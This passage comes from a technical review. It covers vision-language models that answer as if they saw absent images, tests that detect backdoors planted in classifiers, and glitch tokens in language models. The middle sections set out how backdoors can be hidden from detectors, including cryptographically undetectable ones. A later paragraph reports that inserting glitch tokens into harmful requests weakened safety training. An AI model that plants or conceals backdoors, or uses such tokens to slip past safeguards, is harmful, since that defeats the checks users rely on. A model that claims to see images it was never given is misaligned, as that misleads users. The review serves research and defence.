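| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

The first two benchmarks have five options per question, so guessing would score 20%. The paper states that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. In this table, that is false for Gemini-3-Pro on medical and microscopy questions, where the images more than doubled its score.

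GPT-5.1's accuracy on questions without their images fell on all three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues added an instruction that said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better answering as if the image were there in 23 subject categories and better guessing in 5, with 2 tied. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes, and that pretending to see gives it access to patterns that it doesn't use when it guesses. The gap is probably real, but they measured it on one model, and the added instruction also asked for a reason for the answer, so the prompts differed in more than whether they mentioned the missing image. The result still undermines the common practice of asking models to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image.

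They also built a partial-input baseline in the 2018 style by training a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. The model could evidently infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions. The result doesn't directly show whether the larger models use that wording when they have the X-ray.

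### Looking inside the model while it has the image

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (June 2026) investigated whether models also do this when an image is present. The output alone doesn't show whether they do, so the researchers used a proxy. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it needed an image when none was provided. Slightly rewording a question sometimes changed the label, which gave them matched pairs about the same image.

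They then trained linear classifiers (probes) to predict the label from a model's activations when it was given the image. Guessing would be right half the time. In one set of tests on matched pairs, the probes were right 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B, depending on the benchmark, and 57% to 72% for a larger Qwen model. A classifier given only the words of the responses was right 58% to 67% of the time for Ovis and 45% to 59% for Qwen. So the activations seem to contain some information about the label that the wording doesn't, though often not much.

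Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image did far better, reaching 97% on radiology questions. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the label already depends on how similar the two responses are. The researchers averaged activations over the words of those responses, so similar responses should give similar activations whatever the model did with the image. The label is also unreliable, because a model that reads an X-ray correctly may give the same answer it would have guessed without the image.

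Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that two mechanisms are at work. A model might answer using only patterns it learned from text, or it might form something like a false image internally and answer from that. To see how much the text helps, they compare the log-probability of the right answer given the question with its log-probability given only "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the question raised the log-probability by an average of 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but lowered it by 0.41 on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark. Mirage-like responses were still common on VQA-RAD, so they suspect the model forms false images there. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet tested it by altering the relevant activations.

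### Why training does not discourage it

An October 2026 paper by Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explains the behaviour from the training loss. The usual loss for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. The lowest average loss a model can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and image are known. A model that ignores images can do no better than H(A | Q). The price of ignoring images is therefore

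H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

which is the information that the image adds to the question.

Suppose that the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is yes for 90% of the training images, and that the image always settles it. A model that looks can reach a loss of zero. One that ignores the image and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of

0.9 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

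If 99% of the answers were yes, the loss would be only 0.06, and training would give the model little reason to look.

So training does penalise a model for ignoring images, if only slightly when the text is predictive. On this account, it never penalises a model for answering without an image, because the training examples include neither missing images nor static. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question. People mostly collect and ask about scans that show something abnormal, which would explain the invented diseases. The absence of a penalty follows directly from the loss, but the averaging is an assumption.

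Five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 4,751 questions from ten sources without the images. At least one of the five was right on 2,190 of them, or 46.1%. Some of these may be lucky guesses, because each question was attempted five times. On a yes-or-no question, the probability that at least one of five random guesses is right is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%.

| Question type | Number | At least one model right | Expected from guessing |
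|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2,280 | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Yes or no | 536 | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Open-ended | 1,935 | 17.5% | None |

The models did worse than random guessing on the first two types partly because they often declined to answer or returned nothing. Only the 17.5% is good evidence that the text revealed the answer. The five models' gains from images ranged from about 1 percentage point on MedXpertQA-MM to 77 on questions about scanned documents.

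Training experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B give the account better support. Ahmed and colleagues trained the model further on different mixtures of examples, then measured how often it answered as if a blank or mismatched image supported the question.

| Further training | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 49.0% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 56.2% |
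| Correct and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 59.0% |
| Correct, blank and wrong images | 0% | 17.0% | 51.8% |

In training, the desired response to blank and wrong images was to decline. Ordinary training on correct images made the behaviour worse. Adding blank images eliminated it for blanks but barely changed it for wrong images. The last mixture also made the model refuse to answer 22.2% of questions about good images. These rates came from a judge model that tended to overcount compared with human labels, but overcounting can hardly explain a change from 100% to 0%.

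The second and third rows show most directly how informative a response to an emptied input is. The two versions of the model responded to blank images in opposite ways but were about equally accurate on real ones. The accuracy figures don't support the conclusion someone might draw from the blank-image answers alone, that one version ignored pictures and the other relied on them.

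## 2019 to 2026: noise and optimised patterns as tests for triggers planted in classifiers

From 2019, researchers developed tests that use noise or meaningless patterns to decide whether a classifier has a backdoor. Such tests matter to anyone who downloads a model or pays another company to train one. When researchers plant the backdoor themselves, they know what in the training caused the model's response, whereas they have to infer the cause when a model describes an image that nobody supplied.

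### Why a trigger should leave a mark

In a typical experiment, the trigger is a small white square in the corner of an image, and it makes the network assign almost any image to one target class. The square has to outweigh everything else in the image, so an unusually small change must be enough to move an image into that class.

One test is to search for the smallest pattern that moves every image into a given class. For the trigger's target class, this pattern can't be larger than the trigger, which already moves every image there. For other classes, it should be much larger. The network might also assign noise to the target class unusually often, but this is less certain. It would have to have learned the trigger so loosely that inputs faintly resembling it still push its output towards that class.

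### Searching for the smallest pattern

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, built a test around this search. For each pixel of an image x, they calculate

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

where Δ is the pattern's colour at that pixel and m, the mask, runs from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it). The search adjusts m and Δ by gradient descent to minimise

loss for class t on x′ + λ · (sum of m over all pixels)

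The first term falls as more images move into class t, and the second keeps the pattern small. The search adjusts λ as it runs so that the pattern moves more than 99% of the images into class t. It then repeats for the next class.

An outlier rule compares the resulting sizes. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

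The rule flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. If five classes need patterns of 20, 90, 100, 110 and 120 pixels, the median is 100 and the MAD is 10. The first class has an index of 80/14.8, or 5.4, so the rule flags it.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and a clean version of each. The highest index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. But the rule also flagged 23 classes with no planted trigger in a backdoored network that recognised 1,283 faces, and one such class in another face network. Wang and colleagues consider this harmless because those classes are easier to reach than others. Still, it means that a class being easy to reach doesn't prove that somebody planted a trigger for it.

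The patterns look like nonsense, but the search measures their effect on real images, an advantage over plain static. Wang and colleagues also checked whether each pattern worked through the planted backdoor or some other weakness. They briefly retrained each network on correctly labelled images, some of which carried the recovered pattern, and then tested whether the original trigger still worked. As a control, they retrained on clean images alone.

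| Network | Trigger size (pixels) | Recovered size | Trigger success after retraining with pattern | After retraining on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Faces, neuron-targeted square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 3.7% | 10.9% |
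| Faces, neuron-targeted watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first four networks, the trigger stopped working only after retraining with the pattern, which is strong evidence that both relied on the same mechanism. The last two came from attackers who had designed the trigger to excite chosen neurons. Retraining these two on clean images alone removed most or all of the trigger's effect, so the retraining reveals little about the pattern. In the network with the square, the test correctly found the target class but not the trigger itself, and another experiment suggests that the pattern and trigger partly used different neurons. Wang and colleagues disabled the 30% of neurons in one layer of that network that responded most to the recovered pattern. The pattern's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

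The method is slow because it runs a separate search for every class. Searching the network with 1,283 faces took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a version that drops unlikely classes early. Larger networks could take up to 17 days. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) avoids this search by feeding each new network a fixed set of patterns, optimised in advance to reveal backdoors.

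### Raising the noise level

Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, dropped optimisation altogether. They borrowed an idea from chemistry, where a titration adds one solution to another gradually and records when a reaction occurs. Their version adds random noise with standard deviation σ to a set of images and records

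T = share of the noisy images for which the network's confidence exceeds γ

where γ is a threshold such as 0.95. Repeating this at higher and higher σ gives a titration curve. In a backdoored network, T rose quickly towards 1, because the target class acted as a "sink" that attracted noisy images with high confidence. In a clean network it rose slowly. Pure noise with no image underneath gave nearly the same curves, so the test doesn't need any data.

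The sink, or drift towards the target, appears only when the noise is strong enough for the network's nonlinearity to matter. Faint noise changes a logit by approximately the sum of each pixel's change times the logit's gradient for that pixel. Since the noise averages zero, so does this linear response, which therefore can't produce the drift.

The figures below are for pure noise and γ = 0.95, with a 3 × 3 patch as the trigger.

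| Network and dataset | σ | T, clean | T, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9% to 96.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6% to 99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0% to 99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8% to 99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6% to 99.9% |

All 15 networks with a watermark as the trigger scored 100%. Each test took less than two seconds.

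Another experiment supports the link between the noise response and the backdoor. Erichson and colleagues trained networks with fainter and fainter triggers. Below a certain strength the trigger stopped working, and T dropped at about the same point. Changing the labels of some training images therefore raised T only if the network learned a working trigger.

The gaps in the table still overstate how well the test would do on an unknown network. Erichson and colleagues chose σ for each row after seeing where the clean and backdoored curves differed most, and each row has only one clean network. Hein and colleagues found that clean networks also make confident predictions on noise, which Erichson and colleagues suggest are a signature of backdoors. Erichson and colleagues' own clean network became more confident as noise increased when they tested it early in training. A low score doesn't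 rule out a backdoor, because an attacker might be able to train away the confidence on noise, as Hein and colleagues did with a clean network.

### Noise fed straight into the final layers

A classifier has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a head, usually the last layer or two, which turns those numbers into logits. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) feed random numbers directly into the head. They average each class's probability over many such inputs. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, they report a backdoor and name that class as the target.

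For a head with one linear layer, we can see what the noise picks up. The logit for class i is

z_i = w_i·h + b_i

where h is the list of numbers from the backbone, w_i the weights for the class and b_i its bias. If each entry of h is random between 0 and 1, it averages one half, so the average logit is half the sum of the weights plus the bias. In a ResNet18, h has 512 entries. If training on triggered images has raised every weight for the target by just 0.01, its average logit rises by 0.5 × 512 × 0.01 = 2.56, which multiplies its odds against any other class by about 13. A difference too small to notice in any single weight becomes obvious in the response to noise.

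The noise must suit the numbers that the network's backbone produces. Many backbones produce only non-negative numbers, and for most of these Yu and colleagues draw the noise from the range 0 to 1. Other backbones produce both positive and negative numbers, so for these they use a normal distribution centred on zero. For one architecture, the wrong choice reduced the share of backdoored models that the test caught from 98.1% to 57.1%.

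The method detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking 12.69 milliseconds per model. Yu and colleagues compared it with older detectors on a smaller set of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models.

| Method | What it examines | Backdoors caught | Clean models flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Smallest pattern for each class | 56% | 14% | 4 minutes to over 24 hours |
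| MM-BD | Largest gap between logits, found by gradient search | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| BARBIE | Activations optimised near the output | 87.9% | 59.1% | 1.7 hours |
| DQ | Average weights in the last layer | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Head probing | Response of the head to noise | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12 milliseconds |

The Neural Cleanse percentages here are calculated from its results on each dataset, which do not match the overall figures that the paper prints.

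The new method needs no images, but it needs other models to set its thresholds. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks, and acknowledge that doing this may be difficult for a new architecture. A false alarm rate of 2.11% is also high for screening a public collection. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scan of 100,000 models would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 2,100.

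The noise may not be essential. In a companion paper, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculated several statistics from the last layer's weights and biases, without any input. They caught 97.17% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones. Much of what head probing detects is therefore a lopsided final layer, and noise is one convenient way to measure it. Neither method reveals what the trigger looks like, because both bypass the part of the network that processes images.

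### Triggers that escape

A search for small patches can miss backdoors whose triggers are large, numerous or spread out. On a traffic-sign network with 32 × 32 images, Neural Cleanse stopped detecting square triggers once they were larger than 14 × 14 pixels, because the patterns it found for classes without a trigger were of a similar size. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 classes each had their own trigger, since small patterns were no longer unusual. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, note that it can miss triggers spread across the whole image, such as a faint overlay or a slight warping. Some attacks also vary the trigger with the image, so there is no single pattern to find.

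A trigger may also work only on images from one class. Neural Cleanse can look for such a trigger by searching every pair of classes, and it found one in a digit network. With 43 classes, this takes 1,806 searches instead of 43.

Head probing doesn't depend on the trigger's appearance, and it did well on many of these cases. Yu and colleagues tested it on 21 types of attack, including warped, overlaid and image-dependent triggers. In a separate test on attacks designed to evade detection, including one that uses different triggers for different groups of images, it caught 87 of 88 backdoored models. Some backdoors send each class to a different target. For these, they compared a model's whole pattern of responses with the average for clean models, and caught 693 of 700.

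The evidence is still weak for semantic triggers, which are ordinary objects or scenes, because tests of all three methods have concentrated on artificial patterns. An object such as a fork can appear at any size or angle, so one fixed patch may not represent it well.

Attackers who know about a detector are a more serious problem. Yu and colleagues left a clean head unchanged and confined the backdoor to the backbone, which reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Head probing then detected only 10.7% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs. Feeding the noise in one block earlier raised detection to 92.1% and 89.3%, though an attacker could anticipate that too. Planting a backdoor therefore often makes the head lopsided, but a backdoor can work without this effect.

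### A backdoor that no query can reveal

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used digital signatures to prove that even cleverly chosen inputs will not catch every backdoor.

In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do, an assumption that most of modern cryptography relies on. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

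A classifier could run a signature check alongside an ordinary network. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature. The classifier returns the network's answer unless the signature is valid, in which case the check overrides it. Whoever holds the secret key can slightly change any input to get whatever label they want.

For everyone else, this classifier behaves just like the ordinary network. An input on which the two differ must contain a valid signature, so anyone who found one would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out. This holds however testers choose inputs, whether they use noise, optimised patterns or any future method that runs in a feasible time. The backdoored classifier's titration curve would match the ordinary network's, and a search for small patterns would find no unusual class.

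The tests worked in the earlier experiments because the networks had learned their triggers loosely. The patterns that Wang and colleagues recovered often had missing pixels or the wrong colours and still worked. A signature with one wrong digit is invalid, so noise that only comes close to the trigger won't activate it.

Someone who can read the weights might still notice the checking circuit, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. Their separate result for white-box access covers only simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. In one version, the weights vary slightly more than usual along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Covariance analysis, which recovered a filter from noise in the experiments on nerve cells, is a way to find this kind of extra variance. Here the excess is too small for any efficient algorithm to detect, assuming that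 a well-studied problem called sparse PCA is as hard as researchers believe.

### Extending the result to modern networks

Two papers from May 2026 are attempts to extend white-box undetectability to the networks that people use. Choudhary and colleagues add a weak hidden signal to the fully connected layers of a trained image classifier, along with random noise that masks it. They prove that distinguishing the altered model from a clean one is at least as hard as sparse PCA, but the clean model in this proof is the original network with similar noise added to its weights.

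Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that such a model does not occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise leaves the clean model's answers unchanged, so a sound detector should not flag that model. Both points are fair. The proof rules out a detector that can tell the two noisy models apart, but an inspector who found unexplained noise in a model's weights could still reasonably reject the model.

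Three backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, did little better than guessing in experiments on nine combinations of network and dataset. Their average advantage was 0.12, where 0 is chance. The backdoored networks were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than clean ones, so a customer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger drops.

Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor by strengthening a direction that a network already uses to tell two classes apart. They tested ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer on photographs and medical images, but they only conjecture that nobody can detect the change in practice. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. The standard version of Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on every class, while this trigger moves images from one class to another, which makes the result less surprising.

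Their results also make it harder to distinguish a planted backdoor from a natural weakness, because the same triggers often fooled the clean networks. In one Vision Transformer, a trigger caused cars to be classified as trucks 91% of the time before the backdoor was planted and 95% afterwards. In another, which classified blood cells, the trigger's success rate rose from 0% to 89%, so the planted change accounted for almost all of its effect. Neither paper tested head probing.

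These theorems show that an attacker with enough control over a model can plant some backdoor that escapes efficient tests. They don't show that ordinary data poisoning is undetectable, since someone who only slips altered examples into a training set can't choose the resulting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably fail to meet their standard for white-box undetectability, because existing statistical tests pick up traces of it. Choudhary and colleagues likewise note that poisoned examples can leave separable traces in a network's activations. The high detection rates for poisoned networks are therefore compatible with the theorems, but they provide no assurance against an attacker who controls the whole model.

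### Defences that do not need detection

If a test can't rule out a backdoor, the user can try to disable one without finding it. The simplest way is to train the network further on clean images, but this is unreliable. It left four of Wang and colleagues' six backdoors almost intact and reduced the success of Choudhary and colleagues' attack in some networks but not others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can build a network whose weights do not change under this kind of training.

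A customer who specifies the training procedure could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed it. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors are planted by tampering only with those numbers. Such a proof would be much less useful to a customer who doesn't know the right procedure and is paying for the company's expertise.

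Noise can also serve as a defence. The user adds random noise to an image several times, classifies each noisy copy, and averages the answers. A trigger that changes the image only slightly then has little effect, because the average can't differ much between two nearly identical images. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works against any classifier, even one built maliciously, if the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

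## 2023 to 2026: glitch tokens in language models

Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that make a language model respond strangely because its training hardly ever included them. Backdoor triggers also cause strange responses, but somebody trained the model to respond to them that way. A glitch token's text may be easy for a person to read, such as a username or a phrase from a log file, but the model receives only the token's embedding, which may contain almost nothing learned in training.

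### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

In January 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins were using embeddings to group the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share, as they recount in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*. A token's embedding is a point in a space of many dimensions (768 in the smallest GPT-2), and tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together. To see what each cluster was about, the researchers looked up the tokens nearest its centre. The same few kept appearing whichever cluster they checked, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the space is part of the token), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

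Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat these strings. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An earlier GPT-3 model, trained to follow instructions, answered with insults, unrelated words or complaints that it couldn't hear. Some answers changed from run to run at temperature 0, a setting at which the program always picks the most probable token. They guess that several tokens were almost tied and that rounding errors determined which one was picked.

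They then tried every token in the vocabulary and found 374 that the models had trouble repeating. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused". Many were fragments of words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". Completing a fragment is a reasonable mistake, so a failure to repeat a token doesn't by itself show that training neglected it. The other 133 produced the odder behaviour.

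Rumbelow and Watkins also tested three models with public weights, using prompts that contained examples of correct repetition. GPT-J, a model from another developer, uses the GPT-2 vocabulary.

| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is the most useful control. All three models could repeat random letters and digits, which split into familiar tokens, so lack of meaning did not cause their failures on glitch tokens.

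Readers soon traced many of the strings. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one comment at a time. Its most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. Other strings came from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons, Rocket League crash logs, and modifications for Kerbal Space Program. One reader suggested that ChatGPT turned " TheNitromeFan" into a number because the name nearly always appeared among numbers. That would mean the model had learned something from a few surviving examples, but the evidence is mixed. ChatGPT repeated " Smartstocks", another name from the same forum, as "Followers" and a couple of weeks later as "406".

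### Why a vocabulary contains tokens the model never learned

Most developers build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a body of text into a new unit. A username that appears 100,000 times can easily get its own entry. Developers then train the model on a different or more heavily filtered body of text. If the filter removes threads of bare numbers, the username stays in the vocabulary even though its examples are gone from the training text. This account fits the strings well, although it is an inference about data that OpenAI has not released.

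Every embedding starts with random values. At each training step, the input side of the network updates only the embeddings of tokens that occur in that step's text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the decay and e₀ the initial embedding, then a token that never occurs has, after t steps, the embedding

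e_t = (1 − ηλ)^t · e₀

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.0003 and the weight decay λ is 0.1, so ηλ = 0.00003. After 100,000 steps, an unused embedding has shrunk to 0.99997^100,000, or about 5%, of its original norm (its length as a vector). The norm halves roughly every 23,000 steps. In a real run the learning rate changes, so the shrinkage depends on the sum of ηλ over all the steps. Some developers exempt embeddings from decay, so an unused embedding stays at or near its initial value. Its direction is random with or without decay.

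Training changes a token's output weights, which produce its logit, even if the token never appears in the data. When a token is not the correct next one, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit equals the probability the model gave it. Training therefore pushes down an unused token's logit, by less and less as the token's probability approaches zero. GPT-2 uses the same numbers for a token's embedding and its output weights, so these updates also change the unused token's embedding. GPT-J keeps the two separate, so updates to the output weights leave the embedding unchanged.

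This may partly explain why glitch tokens lie in different places in different models. Rumbelow and Watkins found them unusually close to the average position of all tokens in GPT-2 small and GPT-J, but among the farthest from it in GPT-2 XL. Both GPT-2 models use the same weights for input and output, so weight sharing can't be the whole explanation. Because the positions vary between models, distance from the average isn't a reliable way to detect glitch tokens.

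When a glitch token appears in a prompt, the later layers receive a vector they never learned to process. ChatGPT sometimes behaved as if there were a gap in the text. One user asked it to repeat "2+5=ertodd", and it returned "2+5=7". The 7 clearly came from the sum, not from anything the model had learned about "ertodd". Much of what looks like a response to a glitch token may be a response to the surrounding text.

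### Finding them systematically

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a more systematic search for glitch tokens in models with public weights. They rank tokens by indicators of how little training affected them. In models that keep input and output weights separate, one indicator is the norm of the token's input embedding. Another is how similar the token's output weights are to those of vocabulary entries known to be unused, such as reserved tokens. Training lowers the probability of all unused tokens in the same contexts, so their output weights end up pointing in similar directions.

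An indicator only supplies candidates, so Land and Bartolo then test them. They take roughly the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and ask the model to repeat each token, using three different prompts. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on all three prompts. Confirmed tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, or 50 to 500 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000.

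OLMo's training data is public, so the indicators could be checked against it directly. They tracked how often each token occurred, for common tokens as well as rare ones. This is much stronger evidence than a strange reply, because it compares a measurement of the weights with a known fact about training.

Among later detectors, GlitchHunter looks for clusters of glitch tokens in embedding space, GlitchProber examines activations in intermediate layers, and GlitchMiner uses gradients to search for tokens that a model can't repeat. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *GlitchPatch*. They ask a model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and call it a glitch token if the model fails any of the three.

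| Model | Vocabulary | Glitch tokens | Share | Repaired by GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 22,026 | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 15,878 | 12.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 48,287 | 18.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 36,045 | 13.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 | 11.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 6,240 | 19.5% | 81.5% |

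These shares are more than ten times those that Land and Bartolo typically found, but they measure something different, because a model can have learned what a word means and still miscount its letters. Tokens that failed only the character count made up between 15% and 29% of each model's total. The two Llama models have the same vocabulary, but the larger one failed on about 6,000 fewer tokens, probably in part because larger models spell and count better. The table is a fair guide to how often tokens cause errors, but not to how many tokens were undertrained.

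### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

Language models still have glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In their example of the harm, a model described an icon library correctly when the user wrote "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when the user wrote "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token.

One repair is to delete the merge that creates the glitch token, so that the model receives the text as smaller, familiar pieces. Doing this for every glitch token fixed 37% of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke 6% to 10% of the normal tokens, leaving both models with more glitch tokens than they started with. The normal tokens broke because the tokeniser builds some longer, useful tokens from glitch tokens. Deleting "rastructure", for example, prevents it from assembling "Infrastructure".

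For each glitch token, GlitchPatch searches in advance for other token sequences that spell the same text, tests the most promising ones on the model and stores the best. When the glitch token later occurs in a prompt, GlitchPatch replaces it with the stored sequence. The text, the vocabulary and the model's weights stay the same.

| Method | What it changes | Average share repaired |
|---|---|---|
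| GlitchProber | Activations while the model runs | 24.6% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained component | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens that represent the text | 85.1% |

Normal tokens are unaffected because the software never replaces them. Some glitch tokens stay broken because they are single bytes or other short units that can't be split. These make up 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

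The repair also works as an experiment. If the same characters produce a wrong answer as one token and a right answer as three, then the model had learned the answer and the fault lay in how the text was split into tokens. Tang and colleagues tested five models on questions about named things, exact copying and completion of code identifiers, all with glitch tokens in the input. Replacing those tokens with smaller ones raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. A successful repair on spelling or counting tasks doesn't show that the original embedding was under-trained, because splitting any token makes those tasks easier.

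Glitch tokens can also weaken safety training. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests. After the swap, the rate fell to 6.1% with exactly the same text.

### Inferring training data from embedding norms

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models with public weights. Their vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens is essentially the one OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, including in GPT-5. An analysis published that September used the models' embeddings to investigate OpenAI's training data.

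About 936 tokens had a norm near 2, while the largest norms were above 240. The low group consisted almost entirely of reserved entries and a few single bytes, most of which cannot occur in correctly encoded text. Because the tokens that training could not have included are the ones with tiny norms, a tiny norm is reasonable evidence that a token went unused.

The analysis attributed the small norms to weight decay and suggested that anyone who knew the learning rate could use the norms to estimate the number of training steps. That estimate also requires knowing the starting norm. An embedding that started with a norm of 40 and decayed for 100,000 steps at the rate in the earlier example would end up near 2, but so would one that started at 2 and never decayed. As a reader objected, the estimate also depends on whether OpenAI applied weight decay to the embeddings.

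The high norms were more puzzling because they belonged both to ordinary English words such as " accordingly" and " code" and to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites, some with norms above 200. An unused token should have had a low norm, so training had probably updated these tokens. The norm doesn't show how often, because common training methods scale each update by the recent size of the gradient, so updates to a rare token can be as large as those to a common one.

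The analyst asked GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and both gpt-oss models to translate Chinese tokens with high norms and identify their language, four times each. A token's embedding contains no information about its spelling before training, so a model can't work out the meaning by reading the characters. If a model translates a token correctly, the token almost certainly appeared in its training. GPT-5 was right on all four tries for 18 of the 49 tokens in the published results and on none of the four for 19. Claude 4, included as a control, got everything right, which shows that the phrases are easy to translate for a model without the same gaps.

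Some of the conclusions are too strong. The analyst seems to have scored answers by whether they identified the language, since "Japanese" was accepted for tokens that could be either Chinese or Japanese. A model that had learned only that a token was some sort of Chinese spam could then score full marks. A model's failure to recognise a phrase is also weak evidence that the phrase was missing from its training data. The smaller gpt-oss model recognised the name of one adult website every time, while the larger one never did. The larger model may not have seen the name, or may have seen it too seldom to learn it.

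The source of the phrases is even harder to establish. Tokens with more search hits on GitHub, a site for sharing code, were recognised more often (a rank correlation of 0.448). GitHub is a plausible source because it contains spam pages and lists of banned phrases for content moderation. But a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere, as the analyst acknowledged. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI's training data contained some of these phrases, but not that OpenAI trained on the websites the phrases advertise.

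### Gambling advertisements in ChatGPT's output

In 2026 the same part of the vocabulary began to appear in answers to ordinary requests. On 23 January, a developer using GPT-5.2 for a telephone assistant reported stray words after correctly formed commands in the post *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens*. *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, posted by Ryan_Rosztoczy1 the following month, describes lottery slogans in the messages and code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other users replied with their own logs. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes similar output from GPT-5.4.

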